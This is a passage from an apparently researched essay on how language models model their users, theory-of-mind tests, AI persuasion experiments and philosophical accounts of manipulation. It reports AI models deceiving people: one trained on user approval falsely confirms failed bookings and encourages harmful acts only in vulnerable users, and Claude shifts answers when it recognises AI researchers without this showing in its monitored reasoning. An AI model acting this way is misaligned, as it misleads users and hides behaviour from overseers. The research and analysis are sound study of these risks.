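This measures how much of the gap between the simple method's score and a perfect score the probe closes. For gender, the share is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. The gap is so small that a difference of one or two points changes the result greatly, and Garg advises against relying on it. Other well-known probes do much better by this measure. One was trained to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested on statements about Spanish words. It scored 0.97, against 0.49 for wording alone, so its share was 0.94. The objection therefore applies not to probes in general but to cases where the text already contains the answer, and Chen and colleagues had asked for conversations that contained it.

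So the figures of 94% to 98% don't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. As Garg says, they don't rule one out either, because when the text clearly reveals the user's attributes, a model that represents the user and one that doesn't will produce the same score. The same question applies to the newer work, since word counts might also predict much of what a model assumes about someone.

One way round the problem is to keep the giveaway word and change whom it describes. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of Chen's co-authors, did this in their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They compared how rich the probe rated the user after "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and after "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated this for a range of brands from Kia upwards. They described the question as a choice between a "world model" and a "word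 model", and counted the result in favour of a user model. This is better evidence than raw accuracy, though a classifier that counts pairs of words could also learn that "I have" matters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sentences about rich neighbours serve the same purpose.

### Why steering helps to answer the objection

Steering does not change the text. The question about Hawaii was worded the same way both times, so the wording cannot explain why the direct flights disappeared. Something in the activations must have affected the reply, and a word counter has no activations to edit. The control probes in the table were worse than word counts at reading the user's attributes, but they worked nearly every time when Chen and colleagues used them to change the model's replies.

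Still, changing a model's activations can produce an effect that never occurs naturally. Llama-2-Chat was trained on a lot of text about poverty, so strengthening whatever it associates with poverty may make a reply sound as if it were meant for a poor person, even if the model doesn't normally track its users' wealth. Chen and colleagues intervened strongly on ten layers at once, and their judge only had to tell apart replies steered in opposite directions.

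Taking something away is a better test. If a clue in the conversation normally changes the reply, and removing the matching pattern from the activations stops this, then the model was probably using that pattern. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this with film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one neutral and one with clues such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang "no cap", and ended both by asking for five films. For each pair, they calculated

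ΔA = A(with clues) − A(neutral)

where A is the activations at the end of the final question. If the clues made no difference inside the model, ΔA would be zero. In five models, they compared its size with how much the recommendations changed. The link was strong for some clues, with correlations of up to 0.87, and weak where the recommendations hardly changed.

They then removed the direction of ΔA from the activations while three of the models wrote their lists. This could suppress the effect of the clues, and it often worked better than an instruction to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the stereotyping worse. The models' general abilities were mostly unaffected. When a conversation contained clues about two attributes, such as race and age, removing the influence of only one worked for some models and attributes but not others.

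Clues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while clues that the user was white changed them in none. This may be because the models treat users as white by default, which would fit what Holmov and colleagues found.

Together, the steering and removal experiments strongly suggest that models do more than match words. But the models mostly represent which group a user belongs to, as in the Eiffel Tower example.

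People the model has read about are an exception. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude the names, email addresses and occupations of 280 users, details that some products already pass to the model, and compared well-known AI researchers with invented people at the same organisations and with ordinary members of the public. With well-known researchers, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it said it would. The shift was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Invented colleagues produced a smaller shift in the same direction, so the employer explains only part of the effect. Claude mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of the trials, so anyone monitoring its written reasoning would have missed the effect nearly every time.

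That is a response to a particular person, but it depends on what others have published about them. Maya has no publications, so a chatbot has to learn about her from what she types.

### Predicting what someone thinks

*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps a model to know a person's other opinions as well as demographic information such as age and sex. The study used data from Debate.org, a website where people took sides on questions ranging from euthanasia to whether bishops are worth more than knights in chess. For each of 5,775 users, nine open-weight models predicted the most recent fifth of the user's opinions. They did this with no information about the user, with demographic information, with the user's earlier opinions, and with both demographics and earlier opinions. The researchers removed earlier opinions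 that were nearly the same as the one to be predicted, so that the models couldn't simply copy the answer.

They scored the predictions by macro F1, which gives equal weight to "agree" and "disagree" and comes to about 50 for guesswork. The averages were:

- 50.5 with no information
- 56.0 with demographics
- 56.5 with earlier opinions
- 57.8 with both

Adding a person's own opinions to their demographics gained 1.8 points. The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, went from 60.0 to 63.5. So the person's history improves slightly on group membership, as a user model requires. These models were small, with 3 to 14 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

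The results varied by subject. Demographics supplied most of the gain for politics and religion, where earlier opinions added little. For sports, cars and travel, demographics helped less and earlier opinions helped more. A chatbot may therefore seem to know someone well when they talk about politics, because demographics predict people's politics fairly well. In some categories, giving the models more information made their predictions worse.

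### Digital twins

The most ambitious attempts to model individuals are digital twins like those Peng and colleagues tested. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of the largest projects. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews and surveys. Toubia and colleagues built twins of 2,058 Americans from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers from each person.

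People don't always give the same answer twice, so a perfect score isn't a fair target. Researchers ask the same people the same questions again later, and divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

relative accuracy = (twin's accuracy) / (person's test-retest consistency)

Park and colleagues' twins reached 86% by this measure. The Twin-2K-500 twins gave the right answer 71.7% of the time, about 87.7% of the human benchmark. Those figures imply that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

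A figure like 87.7% makes the twins sound almost as good as the people themselves because it compares them with people's own earlier answers, but not with guesses made without knowing anything about the individual. Garg found the same problem in probes. Suppose that giving the most common answer to every question would be right 65% of the time. The twins would then have covered (71.7 − 65) / (82 − 65), or about 39%, of the distance between that baseline and the accuracy of the individual's own earlier answers. If the most common answer were right 70% of the time, they would have covered only 14%.

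Wang and colleagues examined this more directly by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins. They found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment while providing little information about which people differ from the average. For example, suppose six of the ten pupils in Maya's group can say which of 1/3 and 1/5 is larger, and six of their ten twins can too. The twins' average is exactly right, but if their answers were shuffled at random among the pupils, each twin would match its own pupil only 52% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A teacher who assumed that every pupil knew the answer would be right 60% of the time.

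This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that twins built from a full record of someone's answers made barely fewer errors than twins built from a few demographic facts. The twins may have done poorly because many of the experiments had no obvious connection with anything in their records. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how supporters of American political parties think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party ought to help. They also tried newer models and fuller descriptions of each person, which improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to ask.

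Adding some real answers can correct twins whose answers are all too high or too low by a similar amount, but it can't supply information about individuals that the twins never had.

Twins have a harder task than a chatbot in one respect, because they have to predict answers from a fixed record, usually a survey that someone else designed, whereas a chatbot can ask questions. If a tutor isn't sure whether Maya still thinks 1/8 is more than 1/4, it can give her another pair of fractions to compare. Months of conversation also reveal things that surveys seldom record, such as how she reacts when someone tells her she is wrong. Poor results from survey twins therefore don't show that a chatbot would do equally badly with someone it talks to every day, but good survey results wouldn't show that it knew that person well.

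## The difference between predicting a mind and planning to change it

A chatbot's advantage over a survey depends on asking useful questions and acting on the answers. Classic theory-of-mind tests don't measure this, because nothing a model writes can affect a character in a story. In more recent experiments, models have to change what someone believes, and a model that does well on the story tests can do badly at this.

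### The dispute over false-belief scores

The psychologist Michal Kosinski opened the debate in 2023 by reporting that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of theory of mind without being trained to, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman replied that changes to the stories that would seem trivial to a person made GPT-3 fail. Stories like these are common in the text that models learn from, so a model could have learned how the plot usually ends without keeping track of anyone's beliefs.

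Adults also sometimes fail on altered stories, according to work by James Strachan and colleagues cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026). The paper treats it as unsettled whether this fragility distinguishes models from humans. It also describes a harsher test, ExploreToM, which searches combinations of people entering, leaving, talking and moving objects to find stories that models get wrong. GPT-4o answered only 9% of these correctly, which is a worst case because the search selected difficult stories.

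Newer models are more robust. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on the Sally-Anne test or on a harder version about what one character believes another believes. The researchers then wrote new stories using seven of Ullman's kinds of alteration, because the originals had been online long enough for models to have learned them. The reasoning models passed most of the new stories but nearly always failed two of the seven kinds.

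In one story they failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude predicted that Adu would look for it on the chest, and in its written reasoning called the story "a classic false belief task". But the flower had been on the chest, not inside it, so Adu would see that it was gone as soon as he came back.

Some failures were easier to correct. With its reasoning turned off, Claude read a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, because Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and probably doesn't give them a new kind of theory of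 mind.

### How a model tracks who believes what

Test scores can't show how a model arrives at an answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, looked for the method inside three open-weight models. Their stories are simple. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains. It appears to do this as follows:

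1. While processing the story, the model tags each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, so that Bob is the first character and Carla is the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the tags for Carla and the cup together with the tag for the drink.
3. When the question comes, it looks back for the place where the tags for Carla and the cup occur together, and retrieves "second drink".
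4. It looks back again, this time for the second drink, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a **lookback**. To check the last step, they ran Llama-3-70B on a second story, in which Carla comes first and her drink is tea. They then copied activations from the end of that run into the original one. Copying from late layers changed the answer from coffee to tea, as expected. Copying from middle layers changed it to beer, which is wrong in both stories. The middle layers must have held something like "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

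Another lookback tracks what characters can see. If the story mentions that Bob can observe Carla, the model retrieves information about her and adds it to what Bob knows. Otherwise, the right answer to a question about what Bob believes about her cup is "unknown".

So these models don't just repeat the ending of a familiar plot, at least in short stories where they already answer the questions correctly. It is less clear that the method is specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues compared stories about false beliefs with two kinds of task that involve no beliefs. In one, a photograph shows where something was before it moved. In the other, a line of Python code either copies a list, so that the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so that any change appears under both names.

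Working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers measured how much each attention head, a component that carries information from one part of a text to another, contributed to detecting that a belief, a photograph or a copy in code was out of date. Largely the same heads contributed in all three tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.90 between beliefs and code. The researchers also added the pattern of activity that marked a photograph as outdated to stories about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the pattern from beliefs did. They leave open whether the model also has a mechanism that it uses only for beliefs.

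This general method works for Sally because her belief was true until Anne moved the marble, so the model can answer by retrieving the old location from earlier in the story. Maya's belief about denominators was never true, and it doesn't appear earlier in the text unless she states it, so a tutor has to infer it from her answers and then change it.

### Planning theory of mind

**Planning theory of mind** means using an understanding of someone's mental states to choose actions that will change those states. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) take the idea from psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues, and argue that the Sally-Anne test can't measure it because a test-taker can answer correctly by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing any belief to Sally.

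Moore and colleagues distinguish associative knowledge, which covers which behaviours tend to occur together, from causal knowledge, which includes how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, and so what would happen if one of them changed. A tutor with only associative knowledge might know that pupils who choose 1/8 over 1/4 as the larger fraction usually choose 1/10 over 1/2 as well. To pick an explanation that a pupil hasn't heard before, it helps to know that she is comparing the denominators as if they were whole numbers. The tutor can then expect that cutting up cakes will help and that repeating "1/4 is bigger" probably won't.

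A chatbot that does well with characters in stories may not do as well in conversations with users. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, point out that a story may supply facts about a person that a chatbot in conversation would not have. Persuasion is an imperfect test of planning because a chatbot can persuade people with a stock argument that works on nearly everyone. Moore and colleagues therefore designed MindGames, a game in which such an argument should fail.

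### Three proposals and nine facts

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. In a scenario about AI policy, each proposal may increase or decrease the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target knows five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the persuader's favourite proposal.

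Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, first used a simple bot as the target. It gives each proposal a score,

U(proposal) = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + v₃e₃

where e is the proposal's effect on each of the three outcomes and v is how the bot values that outcome (+1 if it likes it, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it is indifferent). The sum includes only effects the bot knows about. It chooses the proposal with the highest score, and in a tie it keeps the one it already favoured. Flattery and appeals to emotion have no effect on it.

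The numbers in the next table are invented, but the disclosures follow the example in the 2026 paper. The persuader wants A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (tie) |
| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | **A** |
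| Also that B increases speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing two of the four missing facts and withholding the other two. Revealing all four or none loses the game. In the 2025 version, persuaders could not state anything false, so the skill was in choosing what to leave out.

In half the games, the "revealed" condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and could win with a single message. In the other half, the "hidden" condition, the persuader had to ask the target, a bot that answered truthfully but never volunteered information.

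Guessing rarely works. Suppose a persuader picks facts at random n times, sometimes repeating one. The chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts every time. The bracket is the chance that picks from the remaining seven facts then include both winning ones. The product is highest at n = 6, where it is 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%. For the games against the bot, Moore and colleagues counted only success rates clearly above 10% as better than chance.

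### What o3 and the humans did

The 2026 paper compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with human persuaders. Each of the three experiments had a different target: the bot, people playing a role with assigned values, and people acting on their own values. The table shows how often the persuader won, with the number of games in brackets.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
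|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| Bot | Humans | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| People playing a role | Humans | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
| People with their own values | Humans | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target thought. It asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game, compared with 6.1 for humans, but it also disclosed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for humans. Disclosing more than half of the facts made it likely to reveal one that spoiled the attempt. Moore and colleagues describe its approach as "scattershot". An older model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in 2025, performing at chance when the target's mental states were hidden and succeeding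 78% of the time when they were revealed.

One reading is that the game takes two skills, finding out what the target thinks and working out which facts will change its choice, and o3 is good only at the second. Humans won only 22% of the revealed games, so having the information on the screen was not enough for most of them. Their results also varied widely, with some people never persuading the bot and a few doing so every time.

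The scores don't establish Moore and colleagues' inference that humans have a causal theory of mind and o3 an associative one. As they acknowledge, o3 might have understood the target but been poor at planning over several steps, or at dealing with a partner that never offers information. Language models learn mainly from people who are cooperating with their readers or listeners and usually do offer information.

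### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people, assigned each person a set of values, and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. With mental states hidden, o3's success rate rose from 6% to 51%, although it asked about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. o3 did better than human persuaders whether mental states were hidden or revealed, but the difference was statistically significant only when they were revealed.

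To find out why people were easier to persuade, the researchers calculated what the bot would have done after hearing the same facts. In the hidden games, o3's disclosures would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time.

Across all the role-playing games, o3 mostly didn't talk people into bad choices. People made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time and an equally good one another 20%. In the remaining 19%, the person's choice was better for them than the bot's, given all the facts. Some proposals suited both players, and people were willing to accept them, whereas the bot kept its first choice in a tie. People also volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which option was best for the environment, so o3 didn't have to ask.

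The third experiment came closest to ordinary persuasion. Targets filled in a survey about what they wanted to see increase or decrease, then chose between the proposals based on their own views. In the revealed condition, the persuader also saw the target's answers to the relevant questions. Persuaders could also win by changing what the target valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

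Here o3 won 17 of the 18 revealed games, or 94%. This is the most striking result in the study but also one of the least certain. If the games were independent, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 99% for revealed games, and from about 26% to 63% for hidden games, where o3 won 43%.

Moore and colleagues left out most of the games they ran with human targets. In the role-playing experiment, they kept 184 of 413 games. They dropped 47 that players didn't finish and 182 in which the target's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't fit the assigned values. In the last experiment, they kept 146 of 422, dropping 52 unfinished games and 224 in which the target's first choice didn't fit the values inferred from the survey.

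This rule existed because a target who has misunderstood the game can't show much about persuasion. But in the last experiment it also selected people whose survey answers predicted their choices well, and a persuader learns most from seeing those people's answers. Seeing the answers gave o3 a statistically significant benefit under the planned exclusions but not under looser ones. Its advantage over human persuaders in the revealed games held under both sets of exclusions.

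The most important result for chatbots is that o3 often persuaded people without finding out much about them. In two of the three experiments, it did considerably better when it was given that information, though the comparison in the last one is based on only 41 games. The information was a few survey answers, and a chatbot's memory may hold more than that after several months. If the benefit is real, a memory feature could provide the information about users that o3 was bad at gathering.

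### Planning what someone will see

Changing someone's beliefs doesn't require talking to them. Anne could give Sally a false belief by moving the marble while Sally was out. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, put models in Anne's position. They turned ExploreToM's stories into tasks in which the model has to achieve a list of goals by sending characters to rooms and moving or altering objects. In one example, the model has to get a laptop to reception and a character called Olivia to the cafeteria, with Olivia believing that the laptop is still in the break room.

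The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. She must leave before the laptop is moved, because otherwise she would see it happen. Harder tasks combine up to three such sets of goals or concern what one character believes about another's beliefs.

Six models attempted 600 tasks, made up of 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people attempted 15 tasks each, using a version with objects to drag and drop. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the humans. Its lead came from the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

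| | False-belief tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% |
| Humans | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |

On tasks that involved only true beliefs, GPT-5 and the humans both succeeded nearly nine times in ten. Giving Olivia a true belief only requires letting her see what happens, while giving her a false one also requires controlling what she doesn't see. This added difficulty is clear in the results of the two small Haiku models, which did almost as well as GPT-5 on true beliefs but failed nearly every task with a false one.

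Slater and colleagues consider this gap a good sign because it suggests that models will be better at informing people than at deceiving them. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, which is less reassuring. The tasks also measure only whether a model can produce a false belief when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted.

The study also allows a direct comparison between predicting beliefs and producing them. Each task that required the model to act had a matching question version. In that version, the model read a story in which the goals were achieved and answered questions about who believed what. On the false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 355 question versions but only 209 action versions, so producing beliefs was much harder for this model. GPT-5 passed 338 question versions and 350 action versions, but these were often different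 tasks. It passed the action versions of 74 of the 102 tasks it failed as questions.

The researchers don't know why. Training models to act as agents may have helped. Another possibility is that a model acting for itself can choose a simple route to the goal, while a model reading a story has to follow the route the story takes. Either way, GPT-5's low score on stories was a poor guide to what it could do.

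The comparison with humans needs some care. The participants were paid volunteers who had passed two practice tasks, and they may have had less reason to try hard than someone with a real stake in the outcome. The participants' success also varied less across settings than that of GPT-5 or the other stronger models. The models may have relied partly on the wording, since moving the same puzzle from a hospital to a wedding shouldn't affect its difficulty.

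GPT-5's 80% is compatible with o3's 6% in MindGames because GPT-5 was in much the same position as o3 in the revealed games. Slater's characters go wherever the model sends them and believe exactly what they see, so the model has nothing to find out about them and no resistance to overcome. Both studies suggest that models are good at working out how an action will change someone's beliefs once they know the relevant facts about that person. Only the hidden games against the bot tested whether a model could find out those facts itself and use them, which o3 failed to do.

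### Newer models

o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, now have more capable successors. The closest evidence on a newer model comes from a game about coordination rather than persuasion. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and a list of four words. The copies had to pick the same word without communicating.

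Suppose one player is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "bread", "anchor", "biscuit" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "biscuit" is a sensible choice, because sailors used to live on ship's biscuit. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "anchor". If neither knows anything about the other, the best choice is "time", a common word unrelated to either profession.

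Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it struggled unless prompted to think about the other player's identity and knowledge. Most of the 13 other models coordinated as expected only 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation, typically because the player who knew more failed to allow for what the other didn't know. In the example, the baker would choose "bread" even though the sailor couldn't guess why.

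The best newer model can therefore keep its own knowledge separate from someone else's and act on the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage, though, because it also wrote the scenarios. The prompts also spelled out who knew what, as the screen did in the revealed games of MindGames. A tutor meeting Maya for the first time isn't given this information, and has to discover her idea about denominators before it can try to change it.

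## When adapting to a person becomes manipulation

Suppose a tutor discovers Maya's idea about denominators and talks her out of it, while a shop uses the same idea to get her to prefer 1/8 off to 1/4 off. Both have used what they know about her to change her mind, but most people would call only the shop manipulative. Philosophers have been trying to explain the difference since the 1970s and still disagree.

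The disagreement over whether manipulation has to be hidden affects what developers build. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that a definition works like a searchlight, revealing some cases and leaving others dark. Klenk imagines a health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and says "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The shaming is in plain sight, so only a developer who thinks open pressure can be manipulative will find something to fix.

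### Four accounts of manipulation

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, but not much else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten ways someone might try to change another person's mind, such as nagging them, making them feel guilty or making them doubt their own judgement. None of these would count as manipulation, because the other person still thinks about what to do. A looser version counts every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, but that would make it manipulative to dress smartly for a job interview or to show smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does.

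Researchers who test AI systems often use some version of this account. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) instead defines it as output that exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. The second definition can apply to a system that has no intentions.

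Another account, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This suits personalised systems, whose users rarely see what the system has assumed about them. The model that left out direct flights to Hawaii when steered to treat its user as poor is a good example. But people commonly call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is hiding nothing. Klenk also asks what has to be hidden. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the fact that an AI wrote the message, and each answer would give developers something different to disclose.

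Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulating people means deceiving them or playing on a supposed weakness. A child's nagging then counts as manipulation if the parent is bad at holding out. Rudinow's account fits more of the everyday cases than the first two do, but it doesn't explain what deception and playing on a weakness, which are quite different, have in common.

The fourth account defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating levers that control another person's beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulation is the attempt to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

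People disagree about the ideal settings for someone's beliefs and feelings, so Noggle uses the influencer's view of what is ideal. On his account, someone who sincerely tries to improve another person's beliefs or feelings isn't manipulating them, even if wrong about what would be an improvement, just as someone who unknowingly says something false isn't lying. Suppose Hansel sulks so that Gretel will let him choose the restaurant. He is manipulating her if he knows it is her turn, but if he sincerely thinks his wishes matter more than hers, he is selfish rather than manipulative.

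On Noggle's account, the same method can be fair in one case and unfair in another. Describing starving children to make a friend feel as much sympathy as the situation deserves is a kind of counsel, but stirring up a friend's anxiety about losing her job to win an argument about where to spend the holidays is manipulation. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere racist who spreads fear is not manipulating anyone, although what he does may be worse. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant of the recent attempts to clarify the concept.

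### The endorsement test

Another test is whether the user would approve of the adaptation if they knew what was in the system's model of them, how that model changed the reply, and what the change was for.

In the philosophical literature, the endorsement test is closest to a question the political theorist Robert Goodin asked in 1980 about whether an influence is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. Goodin also required deception, but the endorsement test doesn't, so even open pressure can fail it.

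The user's approval has to be based on values they held before the system influenced them. Otherwise, a system could pass the test by changing what its users approve of. The test is also hard to apply to Maya, who is ten and may not approve of any fractions homework. For a child, one could ask instead whether her parents and teacher would approve, or whether she would herself in a few years.

Noggle considered and rejected a similar idea, defining manipulation by what the *target* thinks is ideal. One objection was that influencers often don't know what the target thinks is ideal, and so would often manipulate people without knowing it. This objection is weaker for a chatbot with months of records about what a user wants, because it has more evidence than a stranger has about what the user would approve of. However, its training may also have made it too quick to assume that the user would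 approve.

The philosopher Sarah Buss raises a stronger objection, arguing that people wouldn't reasonably reject all manipulation. Her example is courtship, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. If she is right, some influences pass the endorsement test but are still manipulative. The encyclopedia separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong. The endorsement test is better at answering the second question, which is usually the one that matters when deciding what a chatbot should be allowed to do.

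### A tutor, an adviser, a seller and a chatbot

Four cases show where the accounts part company:

1. A tutor withholds the answer so that Maya will find her own error.
2. A financial adviser recommends a savings account and leaves out one true fact, that it charges for early withdrawals.
3. A car seller keeps the buyer talking until they are tired, and only then asks for a decision.
4. A chatbot agrees with a lonely user to keep them talking.

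The table gives my best reading of whether each case counts as manipulation under each account. The last column instead gives my reading of whether the case fails the endorsement test.

| | Bypassing reason | Covert influence | Deception or weakness | Influencer's standards | Fails endorsement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | No | Perhaps | No | No | Probably not |
| Adviser | No | Yes | If the omission deceives | If the adviser means to mislead | If the fact would have mattered |
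| Seller | Partly | Perhaps | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Chatbot | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |

The tutor is a problem for the covert account. Maya can see that the tutor isn't giving her the answer, but not that it chose 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 because it expected her to pick the wrong one. If a hidden purpose is enough to make something manipulation, a lot of good teaching is manipulation. But the tutor could tell her, "I think you can find the mistake yourself", and the lesson would still work. The seller couldn't say "I waited until you were too tired to argue" and still expect to make the sale. Checking whether a method would work if disclosed is a simple way to apply the endorsement test, but it's imperfect, since a surprise party would also fail if the guest were told about it.

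The adviser's client reasons well from incomplete information, so the adviser does not bypass their reason. Every adviser has to leave out most true facts, and the accounts differ over which omissions are manipulative. For Noggle, leaving out the charge is manipulative if the adviser thinks it is relevant and omits it to mislead, but not if the adviser forgot it or sincerely thought it trivial. The endorsement test ignores the adviser's state of mind. A client who had planned to withdraw the money in March would object to the omission on learning of the charge, whatever the adviser's reason. The successful persuaders in MindGames routinely won by choosing which true facts to leave out.

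The seller is the clearest case for the weakness account. The encyclopedia cites Michael Cholbi's suggestion that when temptation has worn down someone's resistance, they may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. But suppose the seller honestly believes that the buyer wants the car and is only dithering. On Noggle's account, this seller isn't manipulating anyone, because he is trying to make the buyer's desires fit the buyer's own reasons. That seems too generous, since the buyer could fairly complain about the timing even if the car turned out to be excellent.

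The accounts disagree about the chatbot for another reason. Noggle asks what the influencer is trying to do, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot is trying to do anything or has a view about what its user ought to believe. Its developer may have wanted only to make a product that people like.

### How harm can arise without a manipulative designer

The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests different website layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones make people stay longest. It might settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody did. One can argue that manipulation doesn't require intention, that it does and so the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone, or that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. One can also blame the designer for not taking enough care.

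Klenk defines manipulation as using whatever method works, with indifference to whether it shows the target any reasons to think or act differently. A system that selects its methods only by their results fits this definition, whatever its designer wanted. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an AI safety paper, takes a similar position, holding that a language agent can manipulate without intending to, as long as its objective rewards the behaviour and the behaviour wasn't a mistake.

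Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeated the following steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users, played by other language models.
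2. The simulated users react to its replies, and the researchers label the best and worst reactions as thumbs up or thumbs down.
3. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less likely.

The conversations covered four kinds of use and began from 128,000 starting points. In one kind, the user tried to book something, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to confirm the booking anyway, because users who heard about an error tended to give a thumbs down. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage those who approved of encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

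A thumbs up is a poor substitute for fully informed approval. For example, a user who gives a chatbot a thumbs up for a flight that doesn't exist would withdraw it on learning the truth.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Most were independent people who disapproved of harmful encouragement. The minority who approved of it were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The text the model received at the start included information about the user's character.

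Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose vulnerable users approve only of harmful replies and everyone else approves only of good ones. With 2% vulnerable users, the approval rates would be:

- Good replies to everyone: 98%
- Harmful replies to everyone: 2%
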